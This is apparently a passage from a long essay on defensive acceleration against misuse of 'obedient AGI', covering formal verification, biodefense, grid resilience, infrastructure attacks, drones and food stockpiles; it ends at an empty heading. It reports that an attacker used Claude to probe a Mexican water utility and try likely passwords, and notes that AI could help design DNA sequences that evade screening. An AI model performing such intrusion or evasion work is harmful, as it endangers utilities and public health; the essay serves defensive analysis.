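*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a similar case, a bug in a system for proving that programs ran correctly. Two companies had announced that they would jointly verify all of its core components. Gunton explains that the work established strong security properties, but only for certain parts. A buyer of a system described as "verified" therefore has to ask which parts were verified and which properties were proven.

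Hardware is another gap, because a proof about software normally assumes that the processor and memory behave as described. Buterin explains that someone who measures small changes in a device's power use may be able to work out its secret key even if the software is flawless. According to Schneier, researchers published attacks in April 2026 that disturb the memory of certain Nvidia graphics cards and can give an attacker control of the entire machine. Developers can include physical attacks in a specification, but only the kinds they know how to model.

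People can also let an attacker in. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Schneier reports that a negotiator who helped companies hit by ransomware pleaded guilty to secretly working for a ransomware gang. No proof about the companies' software could have protected them from him. Verified login software will also admit anyone with a stolen password, because its specification requires it to accept the correct password.

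These limits weaken the claim that defenders will win everywhere, but defenders would still be better off than before. An attacker who has to bribe an employee or get close to a machine takes more risk and can hit fewer targets than one who can break into thousands of systems from another continent. If proofs forced attackers to use such methods, they would lose much of the advantage in scale that obedient AGI gives them.

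### How long the dangerous period might last

Schneier is less enthusiastic than Buterin about any single technique, but their long-run forecasts are similar. In an essay with Barath Raghavan, Schneier expects AI to favor defense "eventually, probably", after what may be a few years of constant hacks. Buterin also calls the danger from AI that finds flaws transitional. The two differ more over how much of the world's software the defensive advantage will eventually cover. Schneier and Raghavan think that depends on how easily people can confirm and repair flaws in each kind of system.

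| Kind of system | Main difficulty for defenders | Protection that Schneier and Raghavan recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, browsers and major internet services | Keeping up with the number of flaws | Continuous testing and rapid updates |
| Cloud platforms made of thousands of interacting services | Telling real flaws from false alarms | Traceable activity, and only the access that each part needs |
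| Connected appliances and industrial equipment | Patches are difficult or impossible to apply | A strict firewall that owners update constantly |

Buterin's argument is strongest for phones, browsers and major internet services. Their makers employ skilled developers, can send an update to most users within days, and will probably have good AI. The spyware kit DarkSword, which Schneier thinks a government probably designed, shows the benefit of fast updates. Several groups used it against iPhones, and a version leaked onto the internet within a week of the kit's discovery. A month later, people who kept their phones updated were safe from it.

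Old equipment is harder to secure. Developers could use AI to write a formally verified replacement for an old program, but somebody still has to install it, and some devices cannot accept new software at all. A firewall helps, but the devices' security then depends on it. The firewall is therefore a good candidate for Buterin's secure core, since one small verified program can help protect many machines that nobody will repair.

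The NCSC has observed that AI attacks are noisy. This offers some help during the transition, because a defender who cannot patch a machine may still notice an intruder and disconnect it. Bono's model suggests that this advantage will erode as attackers adapt. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding ordinary flaws faster than organizations can fix them. More controllers would make this worse. A small criminal gang today has to choose its victims, but a thousand attackers with obedient AGI could try every neglected system on the internet, including many that have stayed safe only because nobody bothered to attack them.

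## Biodefense

Biology is the field people most often call offense-dominant, so it is a hard test for defensive acceleration. A software developer can send one fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, but in biology the attacker has this advantage. A virus that spreads from person to person copies itself, while defenders have to make and deliver every mask, lamp and dose of vaccine.

### Why biology seems to favor attack

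*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the usual argument that biology favors attackers. Developing a cure or vaccine for an engineered pathogen is slow and complicated, the pathogen multiplies in the meantime, and many natural viruses still have no cure. The paper concludes that the world should spread defense-dominant technology widely and keep catastrophic offense-dominant technology from spreading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, he thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

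The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of this question, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. They conclude that biology currently favors the attacker, according to Turner's summary, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). It lists the five asymmetries that they identify, all but the last of which help the attacker:

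- Pathogens spread faster than defenders can develop, test, make and distribute vaccines.
- An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response systems cost billions.
- The attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, plus engineered variants, and can also choose the time and place.
- An attacker can fail and try again, but a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.
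- Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. Turner thinks cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode this advantage.

These comparisons are rough, and the first and third depend a lot on the kind of defense. A vaccine usually works against one pathogen or a few related ones, so a defender who relies on vaccines has to prepare for every pathogen an attacker might choose or quickly develop a vaccine after the outbreak begins. An air filter in a school removes particles whatever virus they carry, and it is already running when the outbreak begins. The cost imbalance remains, because defenders have to install filters in the right buildings before they know whether an attack will come.

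### How much AI helps attackers

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an earlier version of the defensive strategy in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). His plan was to delay attackers' access to agents that could cause a pandemic, detect any that start to spread, and defend people by preventing infection. He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the laboratory skills to assemble a virus. They lacked knowledge of a virus that would cause a new pandemic.

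Esvelt also argues that powerful states have little use for a biological weapon they cannot aim, and that threats can deter both them and rogue states. He considers extremists who want to coerce others harder to deter, and "zealots", who want mass death, impossible to deter. He estimates that more than a thousand extremists and more than a thousand zealots might be interested, but most of them have little or no ability to do research. Obedient AGI could be especially dangerous here if it gave them the skills they now lack.

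The best evidence on whether AI already does this is a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that together modeled how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use.

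Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a reduction) to 2.6 times.

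In the chat records, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often named the wrong genetic sequences and materials, which is one reason the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist. But so few participants finished that it could have missed a moderate effect, and it is weak evidence about later models. An AGI would make fewer of the mistakes that held these participants back, although they would still need hands-on practice. The trial also didn't include trained biologists or state laboratories, which might gain more from the same advice.

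In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) say they think safety assessments rely too much on the barrier of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that the barrier can fail, but not how often, and chemistry is only a partial guide to growing viruses.

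AI developers' own tests have been less reassuring than the trial. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that in 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned that advances in AI are reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. The tests don't contradict the trial, because failing to rule out a danger is a much lower bar than demonstrating it. But the companies' safeguards would not help much against obedient AGI.

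### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a genetic sequence on a computer still needs physical DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore treats DNA synthesis as a critical control point between a design and a living thing. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse any order that matches.

Commercial suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines routinely do this, according to *Building Barricades* (2026). An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has begun to extend the safeguards to enzymes that help produce toxins. The paper also suggests looking for suspicious combinations of purchases, because each item may look harmless by itself.

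Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorized access to dangerous DNA more than a hundredfold. Even that reduction would leave a substantial risk, as in the earlier example with a thousand controllers. Universal screening is also hard to achieve, since a determined buyer needs only one supplier who does not check. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

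AI can weaken screening by helping design sequences that keep a harmful function but don't resemble anything on the list. Screeners could respond with AI that predicts what a sequence does, which would set up another contest between detection and evasion like the one Bono models. Screening is most useful against individuals and small groups who have to buy DNA from someone else, and does little against a state that makes its own.

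Attackers also need information, and Esvelt wants governments to stop funding projects that identify pandemic-capable viruses and publish the results. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a narrower proposal from RAND researchers, who would leave most biological data open but give only legitimate scientists access to the data most easily misused. Someone would have to decide who is legitimate, and a sufficiently capable AGI might work out some of the withheld information by itself. For both reasons, secrecy is better at delaying attackers than at providing lasting protection.

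### Detecting an outbreak early

Doctors notice a new disease when enough people get unusually sick. A virus that causes no symptoms for months could infect a large part of the world before then, as HIV did and as the fictional weapons in *AI 2027* do. Sequencing genetic material from sewage or air can reveal such a virus earlier.

Ordinary PCR tests copy a particular genetic sequence until there is enough to measure, so they find only what the tester already knows to look for. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. Software counts short fragments in each day's samples and flags any whose numbers keep growing exponentially. If infections doubled every three days, for example, a fragment from the virus would become about a thousand times as common in a month. Any pathogen that causes a pandemic has to spread roughly exponentially, so an attacker cannot easily design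 one that avoids this pattern.

In 2022 Esvelt estimated that the United States could sequence wastewater at all 328 of its ports of entry for under $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at the busiest air hubs might cost only tens of millions. Nobody had built such systems at that scale. Data from one site can reveal an unfamiliar genetic fragment only when it has become common enough to stand out, but pooled data from several sites can show the same fragment appearing at all of them. The *Find out more* page of SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, lists later studies of sampling strategies and a 2025 study that tested indoor air for viral genetic material.

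AI could help pick out dangerous microbes from the many harmless ones in sewage, and work out what an unfamiliar genetic sequence is likely to do. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) also predicts that AI will improve detection and crisis response, but warns that it can enable more sophisticated attacks.

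Sewage monitoring fits d/acc fairly well. It requires nothing of the public, and a sample from an airport doesn't identify any passenger. But governments have to share what they find, and detecting an outbreak saves lives only if people have some means of stopping the spread.

### Clean air

Many of the most contagious diseases travel through indoor air. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filtration removes particles from it, and germicidal light disables microbes in it. These measures protect people in the room whether or not they believe there is an outbreak, take a test or wear a mask.

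Ventilation can reduce the spread of airborne disease. Aircraft exchange their air more than 20 times an hour, and Esvelt reports that passengers were considerably safer from Covid-19 on aircraft than in other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings to that standard is expensive and often noisy.

He is more hopeful about far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of roughly 200 to 230 nanometers. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet can burn skin and eyes, so installers have to point it away from people. Proteins absorb far-ultraviolet light so strongly that it barely penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, but viruses and bacteria are small enough for it to reach their interiors. A dose of one or two millijoules per square centimeter cuts the concentration of infectious microbes by about 90 percent.

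Overhead lamps are less effective against microbes that pass directly between two people who are talking. Esvelt estimates that at the limit an American standards body had set for skin, 478 millijoules per square centimeter a day, the lamps would eliminate more than 99 percent of airborne microbes within five minutes, but only about 5 percent of those in droplets that cross from one speaker to another in a second. To stop about 90 percent of these, the lamps would have to deliver one millijoule per square centimeter every second, and anyone underneath would reach the daily limit in eight minutes. Esvelt suggests lamps that brighten only when they detect speech, coughs or sneezes, and safety studies that might justify a higher limit.

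When he wrote, laboratory evidence that the light kills microbes was strong, but nobody had measured how much it reduces infection in human populations. That is a large gap, because someone who works under lamps all day can still catch a virus at home. He proposed installing lamps at an organization's many sites, turning them on at a random half, and testing the occupants for infections over a year.

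Clean air has an economic advantage over most defenses against rare attacks because it also prevents colds and flu. Esvelt estimates that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion a year, or $2,000 per worker. But in 2022 suitable lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square meters. To pay for themselves, they would have had to prevent all of those losses for five to ten workers in that space. Few buildings would recover the cost until lamps became much cheaper. Esvelt thinks LEDs could replace the lamps if LEDs became at least fifty times as efficient.

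AI could speed up the design and manufacture of better LEDs. It would help less with long-term safety studies, which have to follow exposed people or animals for as long as the effects take to appear.

Cleaning the air with filters and ultraviolet light resembles formal verification in that greater intelligence helps an attacker less. A more intelligent attacker can design a virus that escapes a vaccine, but will find it much harder to design one that passes through a good filter or survives intense ultraviolet light. Because these methods only clean the air, they would do little against a disease that spreads through sex, insects or contaminated food.

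### Protective equipment

A mask or respirator protects its wearer even if nobody else has one. Esvelt therefore wants governments to stockpile excellent protective equipment for the workers who provide food, water, power, policing and health care. By his count, these workers and those in critical manufacturing make up just over 10 percent of the American population. If they were willing to keep working, a society could continue to function during a pandemic that killed 90 percent of the people it infected.

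His preferred design is an improved powered respirator, in which a battery-driven pump sends filtered air to a mask. In his rough example, someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units, and a correctly worn respirator in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six. Even one might be enough to infect the wearer, so he suggests adding germicidal LEDs inside the device. The equipment also has to be comfortable enough to wear for long periods and safe to take off when its surface is contaminated.

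In 2022 no affordable product met these requirements, though Esvelt thought none of them required a fundamental advance. AI could help engineers improve the fit and find designs that are easier to make locally. Workers would have to cooperate. They would have a strong reason to wear a respirator they trust if the disease were very deadly, but much less reason if it seemed mild or was slow.

Unlike the other layers, this one mainly protects essential services. Equipping a tenth of the population might prevent their collapse without stopping the virus from reaching everyone else. This layer could therefore be crucial to whether civilization survives, but still leave a death toll far above Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

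### Vaccines, treatments and biological AI

Vaccines prepare the immune system for a particular threat, and treatments such as antiviral drugs interfere with an infection that has already begun. Both can save people whom clean air fails to protect. But Esvelt does not consider them reliable against deliberate attack, because a capable attacker could choose an agent that resists known vaccines and treatments. Decades of research have failed to produce a vaccine even for some natural viruses, such as HIV.

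Scientists can already design some vaccines within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome, and most of the delay comes later, so AI may be less useful here than it first appears. It could help more with diseases for which nobody yet knows what to design, and with medicines that work against whole families of viruses. Buterin also hopes for ways to strengthen the immune system in general, which people could use before anyone identified the threat.

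OpenAI has a program, named after Buterin's proposal, that gives biodefenders early use of its tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving trusted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. The Miami Herald reports that the first partners include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which will combine the model with supercomputers to design medical countermeasures. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

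The program is a fairly pure example of differential technology development, since it gives defenders a tool that others do not have. It is much less decentralized than d/acc because one company chooses the defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Less decentralization may be acceptable in biology, because a model that helps design a treatment could also help an attacker. It is too early to judge whether the partners will produce defenses that work.

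### How many people the defenses must reach

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, ten cases lead to about 20, then 40, then 80. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

Buterin bases his estimate that defenses could stop every known airborne disease on three reductions in R: fourfold from cleaner air, threefold from infected people who learn of their infection at once and isolate themselves, and 1.5-fold from stronger immune defenses in the airways. If each works independently of the others, the combined reduction is

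4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, has an R of about 15 in a population with no immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring R to about 0.83, slightly below 1, so the outbreak would die out. But Buterin's range for the combined effect is 10 to 20, and a tenfold reduction would leave R at 1.5, high enough for the outbreak to grow.

The calculation also assumes that the defenses cover everyone. Suppose they cover only a share c of the contacts through which the disease could spread, and the other contacts have no protection. The reproduction number is then

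R(1 − c + c/18)

| Share of contacts protected | R = 15 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With half of contacts protected, a disease as contagious as measles still has an R of about 7.9. Bringing R below 1 requires protecting about 99 percent of contacts, because each unprotected contact causes as much spread as 18 protected ones. If a fifth of contacts were in homes without these defenses, R would stay near 3.7 even with them in every school, office and train. For a disease with an R of 3, closer to common estimates for the original strain of Covid-19, protecting about 71 percent of contacts is enough.

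The formula assumes that all contacts are equally risky and that the same contacts get all three protections. If each protection reached a random share of contacts independently of the others, fewer contacts would have no protection. Half coverage of each would then reduce R from 15 to about 5.2, and getting R below 1 would take about 97 percent coverage of each. In reality, the gaps would probably overlap, since a poor district without air filters is also likely to lack rapid tests. An outbreak could keep spreading there after it had died out elsewhere.

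Buterin's three factors are guesses, and two look optimistic for the most contagious diseases. If a measles patient exposes people in a small room to 10,000 infectious units, making the air four times cleaner would still leave them exposed to 2,500. That may not prevent many infections in the room, though it could protect people farther away. The threefold reduction from isolation requires preventing two-thirds of transmission. If 80 percent of infected people stayed home as soon as they tested positive, the test would have to come early enough to prevent about 83 percent of the infections they would otherwise cause. Influenza often spreads about two and a half days after infection, which leaves little time for testing.

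Only the fourfold reduction from cleaner air doesn't depend on people's cooperation. With full coverage, cleaner air alone would reduce an R of 15 to 3.75 and an R of 3 to 0.75. It might therefore contain a moderately contagious virus even if people ignored every warning, but containing a virus like measles would require most people to act.

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042, when air filters are everywhere and pocket devices beep when they detect a new virus. Only 60 percent of people respond by wearing a mask and staying home if infected, yet the outbreak ends within two months. The story is plausible under generous assumptions. If universal filtration reduced spread fourfold and the 60 percent who complied prevented 60 percent of the remaining infections, the combined reduction would be tenfold, enough to end an outbreak of any disease with an R below 10. If the filters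 covered only half of contacts, the overall reduction would be fourfold.

### Mirror life

Buterin admits that his biological argument does not cover mirror life, the mirror-image organisms that Choussat lists as a possible superweapon. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules and may not recognize the mirror images of those shapes. Existing medicines could also fail, because many drugs work by fitting the shape of a particular molecule.

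Physical defenses would be less affected by mirror bacteria. A filter catches particles by their size and movement, and ultraviolet light should damage mirror molecules as it does ordinary ones. But if a mirror bacterium could live in soil or water, people might keep catching it from their surroundings even if they never infected one another. R would then be the wrong measure of safety, and clean indoor air would not protect crops or wild animals. Early detection might also need new instruments, since sequencing commonly relies on enzymes that evolved to handle ordinary DNA.

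Buterin replies that mirror life could not produce the sudden, clean victory that *AI 2027* describes, and he finds it easier to see how both sides could defend against mirror life. The first claim is reasonable, because an organism would probably take time to spread through the environment. But a slow catastrophe could still kill far more than 15 percent of humanity. Buterin does not say what the defense would be.

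The safest course would be for nobody to create a mirror organism. That depends much more on limiting research and materials than on building defenses. Every controller able to make such an organism would have to refrain. Most would have a strong reason to refrain, because a mirror organism that escaped into the environment would threaten its maker too. The exceptions are the people Esvelt calls zealots. At present few of them could do the research, but an obedient AGI might do it for them.

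## Resilient infrastructure

Patches, proofs and air filters will not stop every attack, so a world of many controllers also has to survive the attacks that succeed. Infrastructure is resilient if it keeps at least part of its service going after an attack and recovers quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "resilience" more broadly, for a whole society's ability to absorb shocks, adapt and recover.

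Resilience partly addresses Demski's worry that a superintelligence would choose a method of attack nobody had listed. A hospital's backup generator works equally well whether a storm, a hack or a new kind of weapon has cut off grid power, as long as the generator and its fuel survive.

One rough measure of an attack's damage is the number of people who lose a service multiplied by how long they lose it. Suppose an attack would leave a million people without water for 12 days, a loss of 12 million person-days. If barriers in the network limit the failure to 250,000 people and better preparation cuts repairs to six days, the loss falls by seven-eighths, to 1.5 million person-days, even though nobody stopped the attack.

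### Four ways to limit the damage

Hardening makes equipment harder to break. Redundancy provides a spare, isolation keeps a failure in one place from spreading, and recovery restores what has failed. Each applies to very different systems:

| | Power | Water | Communications | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardening** | Walls around a transformer | Valves with physical limits on how far they open | Buried cables | Secure grain stores |
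| **Redundancy** | Spare generators | A second reservoir | Radio and satellite links | Several suppliers and routes |
| **Isolation** | A hospital that can disconnect from the grid and supply itself | Pump controls on a separate network from office computers | A local network that works without the internet | Separate warehouses, so that contamination stays in one |
| **Recovery** | Power stations that can start without the grid | Staff who can run pumps by hand | Clean copies of software | Seed for replanting |

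Redundancy protects less than it appears to when the backups share a flaw. If each of three communication links has a 10 percent chance of failing in an attack, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. If all three run the same software and the attack exploits a flaw in it, the chance of losing all three could be as high as 10 percent. Isolation also has a drawback, because a water plant that disconnects its pumps from outside networks needs more people on site.

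### How a power grid fails and restarts

Water pumps, phone masts and refrigerated warehouses all need electricity, so the power grid matters more than any other system. Its generators must match demand at every moment. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow slightly and the frequency of the current drops. The generators then increase their output, and if that is not enough, automatic systems cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

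Voltage also has to stay within limits. When equipment detects a dangerous voltage or frequency, it disconnects to avoid damage, which can push conditions further out of range for everything still connected. More equipment then disconnects, turning a local failure into a cascade.

Protective devices can contain a grid failure by cutting lines to split the grid into islands. An island keeps its power if it has enough generation of its own and can control its voltage and frequency. A microgrid is a small network built to work as an island when necessary. *Black Start*, from the American national laboratory NLR, says that microgrids need to switch to island mode seamlessly to shield their customers from blackouts and cyberattacks.

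Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, controls and cooling. Operators therefore begin with a "black start", in which a station with its own source of power, such as a diesel generator, starts its turbine and energizes the nearby lines (U.S. Department of Energy, 2019). They then arrange a "cranking path", a route through the network that carries this power to a second station so that it can start too. Powered sections of the grid, called "islands", grow in this way and eventually join.

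Reconnecting customers can overload a growing island of restored grid. After a long outage, heaters and refrigerators switch on together, and demand can reach several times its normal level for minutes or hours. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy*, explain that operators have to reconnect customers in a careful order, starting with hospitals and water stations.

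With the right inverters, local solar panels and batteries allow neighborhoods to restore power without waiting for distant power stations. Inverters convert the output of panels and batteries into the alternating current a grid uses. A "grid-following" inverter can only match the voltage and frequency set by another source, so ordinary rooftop panels usually shut down in a blackout. A "grid-forming" inverter sets the voltage and frequency itself, and grid-following inverters can then synchronize with it.

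*Stochastic Black Start Resource Allocation to Enable Dynamic Formation of Networked Microgrids* (2025) simulates a winter outage in which batteries with grid-forming inverters start restoring a local network at 8:45. Without them, the network would stay dark until 13:00. Three batteries first create three separate islands, which connect to nearby solar panels and then merge. In practice, NLR notes, typical inverters may struggle to supply the surge of current that large motors draw when they start.

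AI could help by forecasting how much power the panels will produce and choosing which switches to close. But connecting all this equipment gives attackers more ways in, as *Two-Step Blackout Mitigation by Flexibility-Enabled Microgrid Islanding* (2024) warns. A million separately owned solar panels may still depend on one manufacturer for remote updates. They would then have the same weakness as cities that all buy their security from one firm.

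### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The Government of Spain (2025) had more than 75 people look for signs of a cyberattack. They found no evidence that one caused the blackout, but they did find security weaknesses that might expose networks in the future. Although the blackout was not an attack, it is the best recent measurement of how fast a modern grid can collapse and recover.

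This timeline combines the preliminary account by ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, with ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026):

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:21 | Operators calm two periods of power swings |
| 12:32:57 | Generators around Granada disconnect, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Generators elsewhere in Spain disconnect, removing another 1,655 megawatts |
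| 12:33:21 | Protective devices cut the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian system collapses completely |
| 12:44 | The first line from France carries power again |
| 13:04 | The link with Morocco reopens |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
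| 00:22 the next day | Portugal's transmission grid is back |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is back |

The problem was excessive voltage. The operators' measures against the swings worked, but they also raised the voltage. Many generators had been holding it down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the lines without doing useful work. When some of them disconnected, the voltage rose further and more disconnected. Some of these generators should have stayed connected.

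The automatic defense was built for a different failure, a shortage of generation. It cut off customers, which left lines more lightly loaded and so tended to raise their voltage. Operators also had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but these had to be switched by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected. No person could have switched on the rest in the 27 seconds between the first large loss and the collapse.

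Isolation worked much better. Once the lines to France had disconnected, the rest of the continent was undisturbed except for a brief outage in a small area near the Spanish border. France could then help restart Spain's grid.

An attacker who struck several countries at once could remove that help. Portugal's experience suggests that recovery would then be slower. Its own plants needed several hours to start, and a line from Spain sped up the restoration from 18:36. Even with help from intact neighboring grids, Spain took over 15 hours to restore its transmission grid, about two thousand times as long as the collapse.

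ENTSO-E recommends better voltage control, new automatic defenses against fast voltage changes, and testing of black-start plants. It says these solutions are already technically feasible, so this work does not have to wait for AGI. But remedies drawn from one accident do not cover failures that an intelligent attacker might cause.

### Attacks on energy and water

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes coordinated sabotage on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The targets were more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers wanted to destroy equipment and data rather than steal money. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, but that the security companies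 ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence.

Different layers limited the harm in each place:

- *The wind and solar farms* lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers' access was deep enough to put production at risk, but that the Polish grid would have remained stable even without all 30 sites. The type of link between the farms and the operator also made it less likely that a break-in at a farm could spread to the operator's network.
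- *The large heat plant* had security software that recognized the destructive program and blocked it, even though the attackers had been inside the network for months.
- *A smaller heat plant*, which serves 50,000 residents, lost its steam turbine and a water treatment system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) credits its operators' quick response with keeping the heat on.

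The smaller plant is the clearest success for resilience because the attack worked and residents still had heat. The attackers also tried to slow recovery at the wind and solar farms by resetting devices and locking out their owners. Defenders should therefore expect attackers to target backups and repair tools as well as the service itself.

These attacks were partly automated, but CERT Polska does not attribute their success to AI. AI played a much larger part in an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that an unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyze the stolen data.

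The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude identified a server connecting the office network to the industrial side as a valuable target and tried to log in with many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

Dragos saw no new techniques in the intrusion, but it was new for someone without industrial knowledge to find the route toward the pumps within hours. An obedient AGI would give every controller such knowledge. Dragos, which sells industrial security, concludes that utilities need to watch for intruders inside their networks as well as keep them out. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* uses the same case to argue for formal verification.

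The failed attacks in Poland and Monterrey are encouraging, but both failed against fairly ordinary protections. They provide little evidence of how infrastructure would fare against an attacker whose AI can find unknown flaws in industrial equipment. Any successful attacks that nobody has disclosed would also be missing from this record.

### Drones and missiles

Good software cannot protect a power station from an explosive drone. For drone attacks, the offense-defense balance depends heavily on how much it costs to stop each drone. The long-range drones Russia has launched at Ukraine cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs several million. Ukraine has responded partly with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

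The cost of stopping a drone is roughly the price of one shot divided by its chance of success. The following example uses round prices and invented success rates, with an attacking drone that costs $35,000:

| Defense | Price per shot | Chance of success | Cost per drone stopped | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large air-defense missile | $4 million | 90% | $4.4 million | $127 |
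| Small guided rocket | $30,000 | 80% | $37,500 | $1.07 |
| Interceptor drone | $5,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $0.29 |

Jervis's test is whether a dollar of defense can offset a dollar of attack. The interceptor drone passes even though it misses half the time, but the missile fails by a wide margin. Firing the missile may still make sense if it saves a $100 million substation, but a defender who does so every night will run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of weapons.

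The cost per interception also leaves out radars, crews and the number of places to protect. Suppose a country spends $25 million to give each of 100 sites 50 interceptor drones. If an attacker spends $3.5 million on 100 drones and sends them all to one site, that site's interceptors will stop about 25 of them and the other 75 will get through. Concrete walls, spare equipment and interceptors that can move between sites reduce the attacker's advantage.

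Ballistic missiles are harder to intercept because they arrive so fast that interceptors must also be fast and precise, which makes interceptors expensive. If both sides had equal AI, better guidance would help attackers and defenders alike, so the outcome would depend heavily on who could manufacture more. Small groups are unlikely to outproduce a state, but a large state might outproduce a small one.

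### Food after a large shock

A blackout or a cyberattack on ports could stop food deliveries for weeks. Basic calories are cheap to store. An adult needs roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day, which about 0.6 kilograms of dry grain can supply. A city of a million people would need about 54,000 tonnes for 90 days. At $300 a tonne, the grain would cost around $16 per resident, plus storage. People also need other nutrients, clean water and fuel for cooking, so stored grain alone would not be enough for a city without power.

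Stored food alone cannot replace several years of failed harvests. A nuclear war, which Byrnes thought an uncontrolled AGI might provoke, could cause such failures if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and cooled the planet. Researchers are studying resilient foods that could feed people in these conditions, including seaweed, crops that tolerate cold, sugar from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen.

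The time available to expand these sources is the amount of stored food divided by the monthly shortfall. If the world had six months of food in store and production fell by half, the store would last 12 months. If grain now fed to animals covered another 20 percent of people's needs, the shortfall would be 30 percent and the store would last 20 months. Engineers could build or convert many more factories in the extra eight months.

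These calculations assume that countries share food. Exporters may keep their grain at home, and poor importers would then run out much sooner than the average. Factories for bacterial protein need electricity, chemicals and spare parts, so they depend on other infrastructure surviving. In a biological attack, however, their sealed tanks would be easier to protect from a crop disease than open fields.

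Food supply may determine whether a catastrophe passes Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A war or pandemic that directly killed 5 percent of humanity could kill far more if harvests and trade then failed. Resilience can prevent many of those later deaths, even after every earlier defense has failed.

### Repeated attacks and occupation

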